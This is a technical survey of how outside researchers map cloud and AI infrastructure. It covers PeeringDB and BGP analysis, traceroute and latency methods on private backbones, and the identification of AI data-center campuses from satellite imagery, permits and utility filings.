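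The team compared PeeringDB with the websites of 152 networks. The database listed 2,023 of their facility connections and lacked another 1,424, about 41% of the total. All the missing connections belonged to 61 networks, which described their locations in detail on their own websites and so were evidently not hiding them. The team checked websites mainly where an entry seemed doubtful, such as when a network that called itself global listed facilities in only one country, so the 41% should not be taken as the error rate of PeeringDB as a whole.

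Gaps in the data can lead to wrong answers as well as missing ones. In the example above, suppose that C is also in building 5 but has not listed it. The second comparison should then give {1, 2, 5}, and the search should end with two candidates. Instead it ends with building 2, even if the router is in building 5. The team measured the effect of gaps by deleting facilities from its data at random. Deleting about 30% of them changed the building assigned to 20% of the addresses, and deleting half left 30% of the previously located addresses without an answer.

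The method can locate some private peering connections, about which PeeringDB records little. In the team's data, 39% of the routers handled both public and private connections, so a public connection could help locate a private one on the same router. CAIDA's *AS Facilities* (2017), a dataset available on request, applied the method to newer measurements. But the method needs a traceroute that crosses between two networks, and both networks must have published which buildings they use. A private backbone meets neither condition, and the method also misses some connections to the large cloud providers.

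### Shared buildings and simultaneous failures

Facility lists can also show where supposedly separate networks depend on the same place. In August 2026 Sahoo and Acharya compared the PeeringDB lists of 47 major operators in ten regions, which made 1,081 pairs. For each pair they divided the number of facilities that both operators listed by the number that either one listed:

J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| ÷ |F₁ ∪ F₂|

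Pairs of operators from the same region had an average overlap of 0.094, about four times the 0.024 for pairs from different regions. The ratio was the same among operators with at least five listed facilities, so sparse entries do not explain the difference. The highest score was 0.42, for two networks in Africa that shared 14 facilities. Eighteen of the 47 operators, forming 153 pairs, were at a single campus.

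Operators in the same region predictably use the same buildings. More usefully, Sahoo and Acharya found that high overlap is rare between operators from different regions. Only 15 of those 976 pairs reached 0.20, the score they had chosen in advance as a warning. They had no set of known building failures to test the warning on, so nobody knows how many real dependencies it misses. A shared building also does not prove that a particular customer's traffic passes through it.

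By contrast, their rule about same-minute BGP withdrawals missed all twelve pairs. With so small a sample, the true detection rate could be as high as about 24%, but that would still be well below the 44.4% rate of coincidental matches.

The archived data contain 648,101 withdrawals, affecting more than 23,000 networks, from the hour around one incident in the Red Sea. With that many withdrawals, two unrelated groups can easily both be busy in the same minute. Actual damage did not fit the rule, because routes came and went over a long period and the East African groups peaked in different minutes. The two cases of cable damage in the Baltic were about 18 hours apart. The archives also contained a false event, a minute in which 22,489 networks appeared to withdraw routes. Sahoo and Acharya traced it to the collection system and removed it.

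Physical damage is hard to identify from BGP data, partly because when a cable breaks, a network with another route to the same addresses can move its traffic without withdrawing any route announcements. A withdrawal can also come from a configuration change or a faulty router. A pattern in BGP data is therefore evidence of physical damage only if it seldom occurs without such damage, and researchers have to measure how often it does.

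The negative result applies to one-minute matches in two archives, and other approaches have done better. In 2017, Giotsas and another group of colleagues combined BGP signals with facility lists and traced outages to the buildings where they began. Sahoo and Acharya also suggest looking for episodes longer than a minute. Even a better rule would be of little use for a private link between two campuses, because if both ends are in the same AS, the link can fail without changing any announcement to the outside world.

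### The public network records of AI companies

AI developers leave little trace in these records. Anthropic has had an AS number since September 2023, according to IPinfo's *AS399358*. CAIDA's *AS 399358* shows that network with two address blocks containing 768 addresses, two providers, and no peers or customers. TheIPAPI's *AS4167* showed no address blocks for a second Anthropic number, and its *AS401864* showed none for an OpenAI number in spring 2026. DB-IP's *AS numbers from 401500 to 401999* includes another number registered to OpenAI.

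The companies reach their users largely through other companies' networks, so none of this shows that they have little equipment at their disposal. Netify's *OpenAI Application*, a profile of the domains and platforms behind OpenAI's services, includes Cloudflare and Microsoft Azure. In August 2025, *Prefix Overview*, from Europe's internet registry, RIPE NCC, showed Amazon's AS announcing an address block with an Anthropic contact. A search of BGP archives for Anthropic's AS number would have missed the block, and anyone who assumed that the announcing network was also the user would have attributed it to Amazon.

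CircleID's *An Internet Infrastructure Perspective on AI Service Provision* describes a study in which older companies, Google and Microsoft, ran their AI services on extensive address space of their own, while startups such as OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic relied much less on their own. Google's and Microsoft's AI services are therefore easier to attribute to them, but harder to tell apart from everything else on the same networks. Smaller GPU clouds may also rely less on their own address space. According to Channel Dive, the market research firm Omdia is encouraging carriers to sell these companies routing setup and address acquisition as managed services.

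Even a correctly attributed IP address may not lead to a specific building. Netify's *Claude* notes that Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, uses anycast, which lets several sites announce the same address while BGP directs each user to one of them. A traceroute to Claude can therefore show where a user's traffic enters the service, but that may be far from where the model runs and need not be related to where Anthropic trained it.

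Companies that run their own data centers have more to list. In PeeringDB's *xAI* entry, last updated in June 2026, Elon Musk's AI company has two exchange ports of 100 gigabits per second each and two facilities, in Atlanta and in Ashburn, Virginia. The entry lists nothing in Memphis, the location of xAI's best-known training site. This is within the rules, because PeeringDB is for places where other networks can connect, but it makes the entry a misleading guide to where xAI does its computing.

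CoreWeave's presence is much larger. In PeeringDB's *CoreWeave* entry from April 2026, it has two ports at each of 15 exchanges and equipment in 20 facilities, spread over eight countries. Two years earlier, CAIDA had found no peers for the company. CoreWeave's peering policy also changed, from open in PeeringDB's December 2025 version to selective by April. These changes suggest that CoreWeave exchanges more traffic with other networks and can be choosier about them. The entry does not show which of the 20 facilities, if any, have GPUs.

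The listed capacities also suggest that these connections are for answering users' requests and exchanging data with partners, since they are far too small to join large training clusters. CoreWeave's 30 exchange ports total 3.6 terabits per second, less than the combined network capacity of five GPUs in Microsoft's design. xAI's two ports together have a quarter of the capacity of one GPU's connection in that design. These totals leave out private peering, for which CoreWeave asks for at least 50 gigabits per second of traffic and two 100-gigabit links. They also leave out any fiber between either company's own sites, which PeeringDB has no field for.

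## 2018 to 2023 and after: cloud backbones leave public measurement

PeeringDB and BGP archives do not cover the links between a company's own sites, so outsiders must rely on traceroute, which supplied much of what researchers knew about the inside of carriers' networks. Traceroute became less useful as Amazon, Google and Microsoft moved more of their traffic onto private backbones, where they could avoid the failures and variable delays of the public internet.

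Carisimo, Weaver and colleagues found in *Take The Long Way Home* that the three companies had five times as many data centers in 2023 as in 2013, and expected them to own all or part of 25 undersea cables by 2024. The three companies and IBM together expanded from 150 peering facilities in 2018 to 244 in 2023. PeeringDB lists these facilities, so outsiders could learn more about where the cloud networks connected to others, even as the links behind those connection points became harder to trace.

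### How traceroute fails

Traceroute relies on a counter in each packet, the time to live (TTL). Each router on the path subtracts one, and the router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet and normally sends back an error message from one of its addresses. Traceroute sends a packet with a TTL of 1, then one with a TTL of 2, and so on, to collect the routers' addresses in order. This works only if every device on the path subtracts one and replies, and nothing else changes the counter.

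Many devices, such as layer-2 switches, leave the TTL unchanged. They pass data along without reading the internet address that routers, which work at layer 3, use to forward packets. Two routers at either end of a long layer-2 link therefore look like neighbors. Multiprotocol Label Switching (MPLS) can have a similar effect because it sends packets through tunnels that may hide the routers inside them. Guo and Su used a tool designed to expose such tunnels on routes between Amazon and Google cloud regions, and it revealed fewer than 1% of them.

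Operators can also interfere with the probes. In October 2020, Marder, claffy and Snoeren ran a traceroute for *Inferring Cloud Interconnections* from a rented Google machine in Los Angeles to the University of Pennsylvania. The first address listed belonged to a university router, although Google had no direct connection to the university. A traceroute from the same region to a British research network did list Google routers, so those routers could reply. They were missing from the first traceroute because Google raised the TTL of the probes after they left the rented machine, which let the probes pass the first several routers without expiring. An MPLS tunnel could not have caused this, because a packet with a TTL of 1 expires before it can enter one.

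Marder and colleagues think this practice probably misled earlier researchers into concluding that Google's routers do not reply at all. By February 2021 Google was handling the probes differently, so a correction that worked in October 2020 might no longer have worked.

Salamatian, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Curvature-based Analysis of Network Connectivity in Private Backbone Infrastructures*, found that the ordinary traceroute program produced no results on machines rented from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. They tried again with probes that imitated the opening of a web connection. These showed a single direct connection between machines with private addresses, and several routers, most of them unidentified, between machines with public addresses. In Google's cloud, machines with private addresses also appeared directly connected, even when they were in different parts of the world.

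What outsiders can learn about a private backbone depends heavily on how its operator sets up the routers. Because Starlink's routers replied to traceroutes, *A Large-Scale IPv6-Based Measurement of the Starlink Network* (2024) could map the backbone of SpaceX's satellite internet service from only four satellite dishes and two small measurement devices. The team grouped routers less than about 3 milliseconds apart into one location. The latest version of the map dates from December 2025.

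### Probing the internet from inside Amazon

Cloud companies rent machines to almost anyone, so researchers can send probes outward from inside their networks. *How Cloud Traffic Goes Hiding* (Yeganeh, Durairajan and colleagues, 2019) used this method to find Amazon's connections to other networks.

Public BGP data show few of these connections, partly because the cloud providers share few of their routes with the archives. The team had to send traffic across the remaining connections to detect them.

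In August 2018 the team rented one small machine in each of the 15 Amazon regions open to them. They divided the IPv4 address space into blocks of 256 addresses and sent a traceroute to one address in each block, which gave 15.6 million targets. They sent only 300 packets per second to avoid being blocked, and the work took nearly 16 days. Only about 7.7% of the traceroutes reached their targets, but about 77% reached an address outside Amazon, which was enough to reveal a connection.

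For each traceroute, the team looked up the owner of every address in order. They took the first address that belonged to another organization as the far side of a connection, and the address before it as Amazon's side. They then probed the other addresses in the blocks where they had found far-side addresses, which raised the number of far-side addresses from about 21,700 to 24,750.

This rule can place the border one step too far out. The two ends of a link normally use addresses from the same small block, which either network may supply. If Amazon supplies it, the other network's router replies with an Amazon address and looks like part of Amazon. The team therefore looked for independent signs that it had found the right border:

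- The far-side address came from an internet exchange's block, so it had to belong to a member of the exchange.
- The address on Amazon's side led to another Amazon address in some traceroutes and to a customer's address in others.
- A machine at the University of Oregon could reach the far side from the public internet but could not reach Amazon's side.

At least one of these signs supported 87.8% of the Amazon-side addresses. The team then used MIDAR to group addresses by router and changed the labels of only 45 addresses.

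Yeganeh and colleagues still had to locate the connections they found. Constrained facility search, which compares networks' lists of buildings, was a poor fit because it needs more probes through known neighbors, and BGP data showed too few of Amazon's neighbors. They started instead from about 8,600 addresses whose location they considered reliable. Some had a city in their hostname, and others belonged to networks present in only one metropolitan area. An Amazon address qualified if a probe from one of the rented machines made the round trip in under 2 milliseconds.

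The team worked outward from these anchors. Addresses on the same router had to be in the same building. The team placed both ends of a connection in the same metropolitan area if the round-trip times to them differed by less than 2 milliseconds. After four rounds, it had located 50.21% of all the addresses and 75.87% of those on Amazon's side. It could assign another 30% of all the addresses only to an Amazon region.

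To test the method, the team hid 30% of the anchors and tried to locate them from the rest. The method recovered 57.21% of the hidden anchors, and 99.34% of the locations it gave were correct. The test assumes that the anchors are right, so the second figure could overstate the method's accuracy. The team asked Amazon, its customers, its connection partners and the building operators for real data to check the results against, but got none.

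### Virtual private interconnections

Some of Amazon's connections were virtual links through a shared switch rather than separate cables. A company that wants a private link to a cloud provider can order a cross-connect, which takes days or weeks to set up. It can also buy one port on a cloud exchange, a layer-2 switch in a colocation facility, and use an online portal to create a virtual private interconnection with each cloud provider on the switch. The company does not need its own AS number, and a carrier can connect it to the exchange from another city. Once its traffic reaches Amazon, Amazon's backbone carries it the rest of the way.

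Yeganeh and colleagues used shared ports to find some of these links. A port on a cloud exchange can lead to several providers, while an ordinary cross-connect leads to only one. The team used machines in the Microsoft, Google, IBM and Oracle clouds to probe about 327,000 addresses. If a far-side address from the Amazon measurements also appeared at the border of another cloud, they classed the connection as virtual. About 20% of the far-side addresses met this test, nearly all because they also appeared at Microsoft's border.

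The true share is probably higher. The test misses any company that uses its port for only one cloud, and some connections that the team had classed as physical had hostnames containing virtual-link labels. Virtual links can also use private addresses, which only the customer's own machines can reach. Outside probes cannot find those links, just as they cannot find a link between two training campuses.

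The table counts the networks that had each type of connection to Amazon. A network can appear in more than one cell.

| Type of connection | Absent from BGP data | Present in BGP data |
|---|---|---|
| Public, at an internet exchange | 2,520 | 200 |
| Private, apparently physical | 1,100 | 110 |
| Private, virtual | 240 | 60 |

Yeganeh and colleagues concluded that 33.29% of Amazon's peerings were hidden from ordinary measurement because they were virtual or absent from BGP. This figure seems to omit most public connections, since it matches the share of networks with a private connection missing from BGP. The gap looks much larger when the study's results are compared directly with BGP data, which contained 250 of Amazon's peerings. The study found 226 of these and more than 3,000 others.

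All of these connections are at the edge of Amazon's network. The study found many more of them than BGP data had shown, but it did not map the links between Amazon's own data centers.

### Errors in the cloud maps

Marder and colleagues described the Amazon team's method for inferring connections as unvalidated. They tested a different program, bdrmapIT, which infers who operates each router in a large set of traceroutes. Microsoft often names the neighboring network in a connection's hostname, which let them check the program's results for 419 addresses. It identified the right network for 87.4% of them.

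Some of the errors occurred because the program rejected real neighbors that were missing from the BGP archives. Removing this rule for the large clouds raised the accuracy to 88.8%. Most of the remaining errors came from routes that changed during a measurement. The probing tool Scamper waits for each reply before it sends the next probe to the same target, and it works on many targets at once. If the route changes partway through, the result combines pieces of two routes.

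The team wrote a new tool that sends all 32 probes for one target in quick succession before starting on the next. This change alone raised accuracy to 97.4%. In the Scamper data, 56 of the 419 addresses came just before a Microsoft address, as though the traffic had left Microsoft's network and gone back in. This never happened with the new tool.

The Amazon study also used Scamper, so route changes may have affected it. But Yeganeh and colleagues checked whether any of their traceroutes re-entered Amazon's network, and none did, so their results may have been less affected than Microsoft's. This check would not catch every false route, however.

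The hostname test is hard to repeat for Amazon or Google. CAIDA's *Cloud Cartography*, a proposal to map the paths from the large clouds to the rest of the internet, reported that few of their addresses had hostnames and that none of those hostnames identified the neighboring network. The companies can check results privately, but they often return only summary figures, so researchers don't learn which answers were wrong. In one earlier study, Microsoft and Google found that 11% to 15% of the neighbors the researchers had listed were false.

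Even when a map correctly shows where a company connects to a cloud, that place may be on a different continent from the computers the company uses. Carisimo and colleagues collected 42.5 million traceroutes from four clouds to addresses visible in BGP in March 2022. For each network, they compared the place where it connected to a cloud with the nearest place where it could have connected. The typical network went about 300 kilometers farther than necessary, but a fifth went at least 6,700 kilometers farther. Some had long leases on fiber to distant cities.

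### Turning delays into a map

Researchers can measure how long a packet takes to travel between two sites and back even when they cannot identify the routers along the way. An operator can delay packets but cannot make them travel faster than light. Salamatian and colleagues used these round-trip times to study the inside of the backbones, and published a shorter account in *A Manifold View of Connectivity in the Private Backbone Networks of Hyperscalers* (2023).

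They measured round-trip times among 21 Amazon sites and among 17 Microsoft sites in December 2019, and among 24 Google sites in November 2020. For Microsoft and Google, they rented machines at every site. For Amazon, they used RIPE Atlas, a public measurement platform with devices in Amazon's data centers. They measured each pair of sites repeatedly for several days and kept the lowest time, because congestion only adds delay.

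The first calculation compares each delay with the best possible one:

residual latency = (lowest round-trip time ÷ 2) − (straight-line distance ÷ speed of light in fiber)

"Straight line" here means the shortest path over the Earth's surface. A small residual means the traffic took a fairly direct path. A large one suggests a detour, although equipment also adds some delay.

The team then chose a threshold and drew an edge between each pair of sites whose residual was below it. With a low threshold, the graph consists of separate clusters, with direct paths between the sites within each cluster. As the threshold rises, more edges appear and the clusters join.

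To find the edges that mattered most, Salamatian and colleagues calculated a quantity from geometry called Ollivier-Ricci curvature. For an edge between sites x and y, it is

κ(x, y) = 1 − W ÷ d(x, y)

Here d is the number of steps between x and y in the graph, which is one if the two sites share an edge. W is the smallest average number of steps needed to move from the neighbors of x to the neighbors of y.

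Suppose that three European sites all have edges to one another, as do three Asian sites, and that the only edge between the two groups joins European site x to Asian site y. Getting from the other European sites to the other Asian ones takes three steps, first to x, then to y, then to the destination. W is 3, so the curvature is 1 − 3 = −2. If each neighbor of x instead had its own edge to a neighbor of y, W would be 1 and the curvature 0. If x and y had all the same neighbors, nothing would need to move, so W would be 0 and the curvature 1. A negative curvature therefore marks an edge that many of the shortest paths between its endpoints' neighbors have to use.

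For Microsoft, a threshold of 60 milliseconds gave one cluster covering North America and Europe and another in Asia. At 90 milliseconds, a single edge with negative curvature joined the two clusters across the Pacific. South America joined at 120 milliseconds, and South Africa only above that. Microsoft's published network map confirmed that the company had direct undersea cables between North America and Europe.

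All three companies had dense connections within North America, within Europe, and within Asia and Australia, and efficient links across the Atlantic. Google's sites in Asia and Australia were better connected to each other than Amazon's or Microsoft's were. Amazon's paths across the Pacific had neutral curvature, while Google's and Microsoft's had negative curvature. Paths between Europe and Asia were generally poor, which the team attributed partly to political tensions that keep companies from laying cable along the shortest route.

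These findings cover networks that traceroute could not map, but at a very coarse scale. At about 200 kilometers per millisecond, a residual of 60 milliseconds each way corresponds to 12,000 kilometers of extra fiber. The 2022 paper uses round-trip times, so the distance would be smaller. Salamatian and colleagues note that studying a smaller area requires more precise measurements.

An edge in the graph is also not the same as a cable. If three sites lie roughly in a line, traffic between the outer two may pass through the middle one with almost no extra delay. The graph will then have three edges where the company has only two links. The team plausibly inferred an undersea cable between India and Singapore from a short delay, but the delay would be the same whether the company owned the cable or leased capacity on it.

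### What 12 milliseconds can show

Two hypothetical sites 1,000 kilometers apart show the limits more exactly. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) estimates delays between data centers using a speed of about 200 kilometers per millisecond for light in fiber. At that speed, the shortest possible round trip between the two sites is about 10 milliseconds.

A researcher measures 12 milliseconds. If the signal takes the same path in both directions and spends all of this time in the fiber, the path is

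12 ms × 200 km/ms ÷ 2 = 1,200 km

The extra 200 kilometers leave a surprising amount of room. A path that bends once, halfway along, has two legs of 600 kilometers each. Half the straight line is 500 kilometers, so by Pythagoras's theorem the bend can be

√(600² − 500²) ≈ 330 km

to either side. All the places that a 1,200-kilometer path could pass through form an ellipse of about 625,000 square kilometers, which is larger than mainland France.

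If equipment accounts for 1 of the 12 milliseconds, the path is only 1,100 kilometers long and can stray about 230 kilometers. Loops of spare cable would reduce that distance further. Researchers usually do not know how large these corrections are, so 330 kilometers remains the safe limit.

The measurement can rule out some routes. A path through a city 500 kilometers to the side of the midpoint would be about 1,414 kilometers long, and a round trip would take at least 14.1 milliseconds, so a shorter measured time rules it out. If the measured time were only 9 milliseconds, at least one of the sites could not be where the researcher thought it was.

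The delay does not show whether the cable runs north or south of the straight line, who owns it or how much it can carry. A small test packet takes about the same time on a link with one wavelength as on a link with a hundred. A backup link that carries no traffic does not affect the measurement. Two links with equal delays might be hundreds of kilometers apart or in the same conduit.

This also assumes that the signal used the private link. The uncertainty is much greater on the public internet. When *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* has no measured delay for a pair of sites, it adds a fixed 20 milliseconds to the travel time for routing and equipment, which is long enough for light to cover 4,000 kilometers of fiber.

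### Sites that rent out no machines

A researcher timing a private link needs a machine at one end that can send traffic over it and a machine at the other end that replies. Cloud regions meet this condition because providers rent out machines in them. But the provider's terms may restrict measurement, and the provider decides how its network treats the probes.

More recent work depends on the same access. *Understanding Cross-Cloud Interconnects* (2026) measured connections between Amazon's cloud in Madrid and Google's cloud in Madrid, Poland and Virginia, using rented machines on both sides. The researchers could load a connection to 70% or 100% of its capacity because they had set it up themselves. By default, their Amazon machine could send 12 gigabits per second and their Google machine up to 32. Such a test measures the service a customer has bought, and researchers can infer little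 from it about the total capacity of the underlying fiber.

A company that uses a campus to train its own models may not rent machines there to outsiders, which leaves researchers without a vantage point on the campus for traceroute or the delay method. Renting a machine in the nearest cloud region may not help, because its traffic need not cross a dedicated training network such as the one Microsoft describes between its AI sites.

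Timing an AI service's responses from outside is a poor way to measure the distance to its servers, because response time can also depend on how long requests wait for a free processor. *WANSpec* (2026) measured how long Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku took to begin answering requests sent from one Amazon region to another. For requests from three of the regions, the slowest 5% of answers began sooner if the requests went to a different continent, apparently because waiting for a free processor took more time than the longer journey.

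An outsider without a vantage point can still guess the route from public fiber maps, as Guo and Su did for their emissions study. They calculated the shortest route between each pair of cloud regions along iGDB's fiber paths. Where a region was not near a major peering city, they connected it to the nearest fiber by hand. They assumed that cloud providers share conduits with other companies and probably exchange traffic in the major peering cities, even where they own their fiber.

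In their preferred version, the researchers also made each route pass through any routers they could confidently locate with traceroute. This required a lot of cleaning because the location database had placed some routers with unknown locations at default points in Kansas or Stockholm. They discarded routes more than twice as long as the straight line.

Estimated emissions from moving data were typically two to three times as high with the preferred version as with traceroute alone, because the fiber map added equipment that traceroute had missed. Guo and Su call this version the most accurate because it combines more kinds of data, but they had no record of the companies' actual routes to test it against. They considered public routes good enough for modeling the emissions of any data center near a cloud region, which was their aim. They add that their system could easily include information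 about private links.

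## 2023 to 2026: finding AI campuses in permits, utility filings and satellite images

When a company does not rent out machines at a training campus, outside researchers cannot probe the network there. They can still study the campus through images and public records, because the company cannot easily prevent photographs of the site and usually needs permission from several public bodies before it can build. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers combine the two. They start from a lead, look for the site in satellite images, and then search for documents that name the owner and describe the plans.

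### From a lead to a confirmed site

A lead can be a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in a commercial database. For example, Epoch AI first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times.

A lead like this may narrow the search only to a county. The researchers scanned images of Madison County, Mississippi, until they saw a large area of freshly cleared land with buildings on it. They confirmed the find by matching the buildings to an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

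*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 Federation of American Scientists report by an analyst who had also worked on Epoch AI's database, concludes that satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers when the searcher doesn't already know roughly where to look. One of its examples is a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the plot contained two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units, which could also have been the start of a warehouse.

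Finished data centers are easier to recognize. Epoch AI looks for three signs:

- **Cooling equipment.** This stands on the roof or around the building and usually appears as rectangular units with fans on top.
- **Backup generators.** These are mostly diesel machines in plain rectangular housings, lined up in rows beside the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation.** This is where high-voltage power from the grid is stepped down for use on the site. In the United States it usually looks like a gray slab covered with metal frames and electrical equipment.

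None of these signs is conclusive alone. Hospitals and hotels also have outdoor cooling units, and a substation may serve a factory next door, but the combination is much less common. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading bays is probably a warehouse. The signs also vary by country. Substations in China and the Emirates are often inside buildings, so an analyst who has only studied American sites could miss them.

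*Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) used similar evidence, checking aerial and satellite images of candidate sites for building shape, campus layout and nearby electrical equipment. It excluded or flagged any site that did not fit. Two groups chose much the same signs, which suggests that the signs are sensible but does not show how often they mislead.

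Image resolution limits what an analyst can see. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images at ten meters per pixel, enough to show cleared land and new roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of 30 centimeters per pixel or finer. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image can cost hundreds to several thousand dollars.

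### Stargate Abilene

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI and Oracle have announced publicly, illustrates the whole process. Epoch AI already had the site in an older database of GPU clusters, so the group did not have to search for it. A series of Sentinel-2 images showed roughly when the land was cleared, construction started and the roofs were finished.

Sharper commercial images then showed substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment. The cooling equipment was in rows of rectangular units with 24 fans each, which the researchers recognized from other sites as air-cooled chillers. They judged from an image taken on September 26, 2025, that two of the buildings were probably fully operational.

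Crusoe, the campus's developer, had published details that the images could not show, giving the power capacity and the number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report. Epoch AI eventually had six sources on the site's power, including direct reports and its own calculations from cooling equipment and chips. This was a favorable case because the companies wanted people to know about the site. When a site's owner says nothing, the images may be just as good, but researchers will have less to check them against.

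A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers also look for signs of use. A satellite camera can record different colors at slightly different moments, which leaves colored fringes around moving objects such as spinning fans. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* classes one building as operational because of these fringes. At a Huawei site in China, the researchers also noted water vapor above the cooling towers and cars parked outside.

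The Federation of American Scientists gives less weight to cars, which show only that staff are probably there. Spinning fans are better evidence because they mean the building is removing heat, but they don't show what the computers are doing or who is using them.

### Records that name the owner and the plan

Most of the useful documents exist because a public body has to approve a data center's effects on its neighbors or the power grid.

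Air-quality permits are among the most informative public records. A data center normally needs one for its diesel generators, even if it rarely runs them, because they pollute. Gas turbines need one too. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often includes blueprints, the address, the facility's owner and the number of buildings planned. Backup capacity used to be a fair guide to a site's peak power, but Epoch AI finds that the largest AI data centers increasingly have backup capacity well below their peak power.

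The permit may also be in an unexpected place. xAI's Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, but the company installed gas turbines for it across the state line in Mississippi, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. A search of only Tennessee's records would have missed them.

Local officials use building permits to check a project before and during construction. The permits tie a plan to a particular plot and can show how many buildings the company intends to put there. Data centers may also need water permits, because many cooling systems consume or discharge large amounts of water. These permits can help identify the type of cooling, which matters when researchers estimate a site's power. Epoch AI estimated the computing capacity of Meta's Prometheus, which includes tents, rented space and ordinary data center buildings, by combining land-use maps,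 gas turbine permits and images of the cooling equipment.

In a tax-abatement agreement, a local government gives up some tax revenue to attract a project. The agreement must identify the property and the company that will benefit, and usually sets out what the company promises in return. Epoch AI used one for Crusoe's Goodnight data center. The company named may be a subsidiary set up for the project, so connecting it to a well-known parent can take more searching.

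In many US states, a utility that wants to build a power plant or offer a large customer special terms must first justify the plan to a state utility commission, because other customers could end up paying for it. The case file can show how much electricity the new customer wants and when, although the public version may leave out the customer's name and the price.

Grid operators collect information about future demand because they have to balance it with supply. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, reported new load announcements in 2024, many of them for large data centers. These reports can appear before there is anything to photograph, but they are weaker evidence than a permit because a company can request power and then build elsewhere or not at all.

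Utilities sometimes publish more than the rules require. In July 2024, the Memphis utility MLGW marked two substations for xAI's first Colossus data center on a satellite image, one of 8 megawatts and a future one of 150. In May 2025, it announced that it was building a substation to supply another 150 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists later saw a third substation, about as large as the 150-megawatt one, and inferred a similar capacity. The agreement with MLGW's figure is encouraging, but the analyst wrote after the announcement, so it doesn't really test the method of estimating capacity from a substation's size.

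### Where images and documents disagree

Satellite images can show whether a company has built what its permits allow and whether its progress matches the picture it presents in its announcements.

At Ajman, Khazna's announcements matched the satellite images at first. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that construction had begun, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed ground inside a new perimeter. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the visible metal framework was still nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna first said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it expected to finish the initial phase in December 2026.

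According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35. Someone relying on the permit alone would have underestimated the site's own power supply by more than half. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines. By July it had approval for 15 permanent ones, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

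Permits and construction schedules can also be unreliable guides to when a site will reach a given capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) forecast that five US sites would reach a gigawatt of total power in 2026. One was Microsoft's site near Atlanta, which Epoch AI expected to get there in March but considered borderline. In late November 2026, Epoch AI put the site at 636 megawatts of IT power. It estimates that cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 50%, so total power would be at most 954 megawatts. The site may be behind schedule, or Epoch AI may have revised its estimate. At Microsoft's Wisconsin site, images showed that work on the second phase had paused in January 2025.

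### What 46% coverage means

Epoch AI's database covered 13 large US sites when it launched in November 2025. Together they had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. By September 16, 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of global AI computing capacity. The estimate for December 3, 2026 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, and the database has grown to 99 sites.

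Even the low end of that interval is twice the original figure. The world's stock of AI chips also grew during the year, so capacity at the tracked sites must have grown faster than their share of the total. A wide interval is expected, since both the tracked sites' capacity and the world total are estimates.

Papers and articles that still give the 15% figure are out of date. 404 Media quotes it and correctly dates it to November 2025. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses it to describe how much of the world's AI hardware open-source research can locate. The paper also applies it to a total of 20.2 million chips, although Epoch AI calculated it from about 15 million H100-equivalents.

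The 46% is a share of computing capacity, so it is a poor measure of how many sites Epoch AI has found. One site with a million H100-equivalents raises the share as much as ten sites with 100,000 each. The five largest sites in the database account for 28% of its total IT power. A tracker could therefore reach a high share while missing hundreds of small sites.

Epoch AI's coverage of the largest American campuses is probably much better than 46%, because it gives priority to the sites with the most capacity, and gigawatt sites attract news coverage and need many permits. The 46% figure alone can't confirm this, since the missing capacity could be in small sites, in large sites that nobody has reported, or in data centers that opened before 2024, most of which Epoch AI leaves out on purpose. This inference is weaker for countries where both news and permits are scarce.

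A list of the largest campuses also depends on what counts as one campus. *Data Centers 2026*, from the newsletter datacenterrichness, describes Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus as the top two sites, counting several campuses in each. Epoch AI, which normally groups only buildings less than about 10 kilometers apart, has no Google site in its top five. Both lists can be right, but their usefulness for studying AI training depends on whether Google uses the separate campuses together, which can't be determined from a photograph.

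Commercial trackers may have more information. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a data center model that also uses satellite images, which customers use for construction tracking, energy forecasts and business intelligence. Because the model is not public, outsiders cannot easily compare its coverage with Epoch AI's or see how SemiAnalysis arrived at a particular figure.

### Small sites, plain buildings and missing permits

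Epoch AI acknowledges that it misses many data centers under 100 megawatts, and that together these could hold significant computing capacity. It tracks some sites of this size, such as CoreWeave's 82-megawatt site in Virginia. But smaller sites get less press, and some occupy existing buildings in cities, where the usual signs of a data center may be absent.

The number of sites under construction makes AI campuses hard to identify. Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*, counts 831 data center sites under construction worldwide in September 2025, with more than 23 gigawatts of IT capacity in total. That averages about 28 megawatts per site, compared with about 159 for the sites in Epoch AI's database. Arnold's figure includes data centers of every kind, so most of the 831 may have nothing to do with AI, but someone would have to examine each one to find out.

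Even a large AI data center can be hard to recognize. Amazon's standard data center can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips but has no obvious cooling fans on the outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building. For now, the lack of visible fans is partly offset because Amazon repeats its designs, as the match between Mississippi and Indiana showed, but a site like this would be harder to identify if its owner had built only one.

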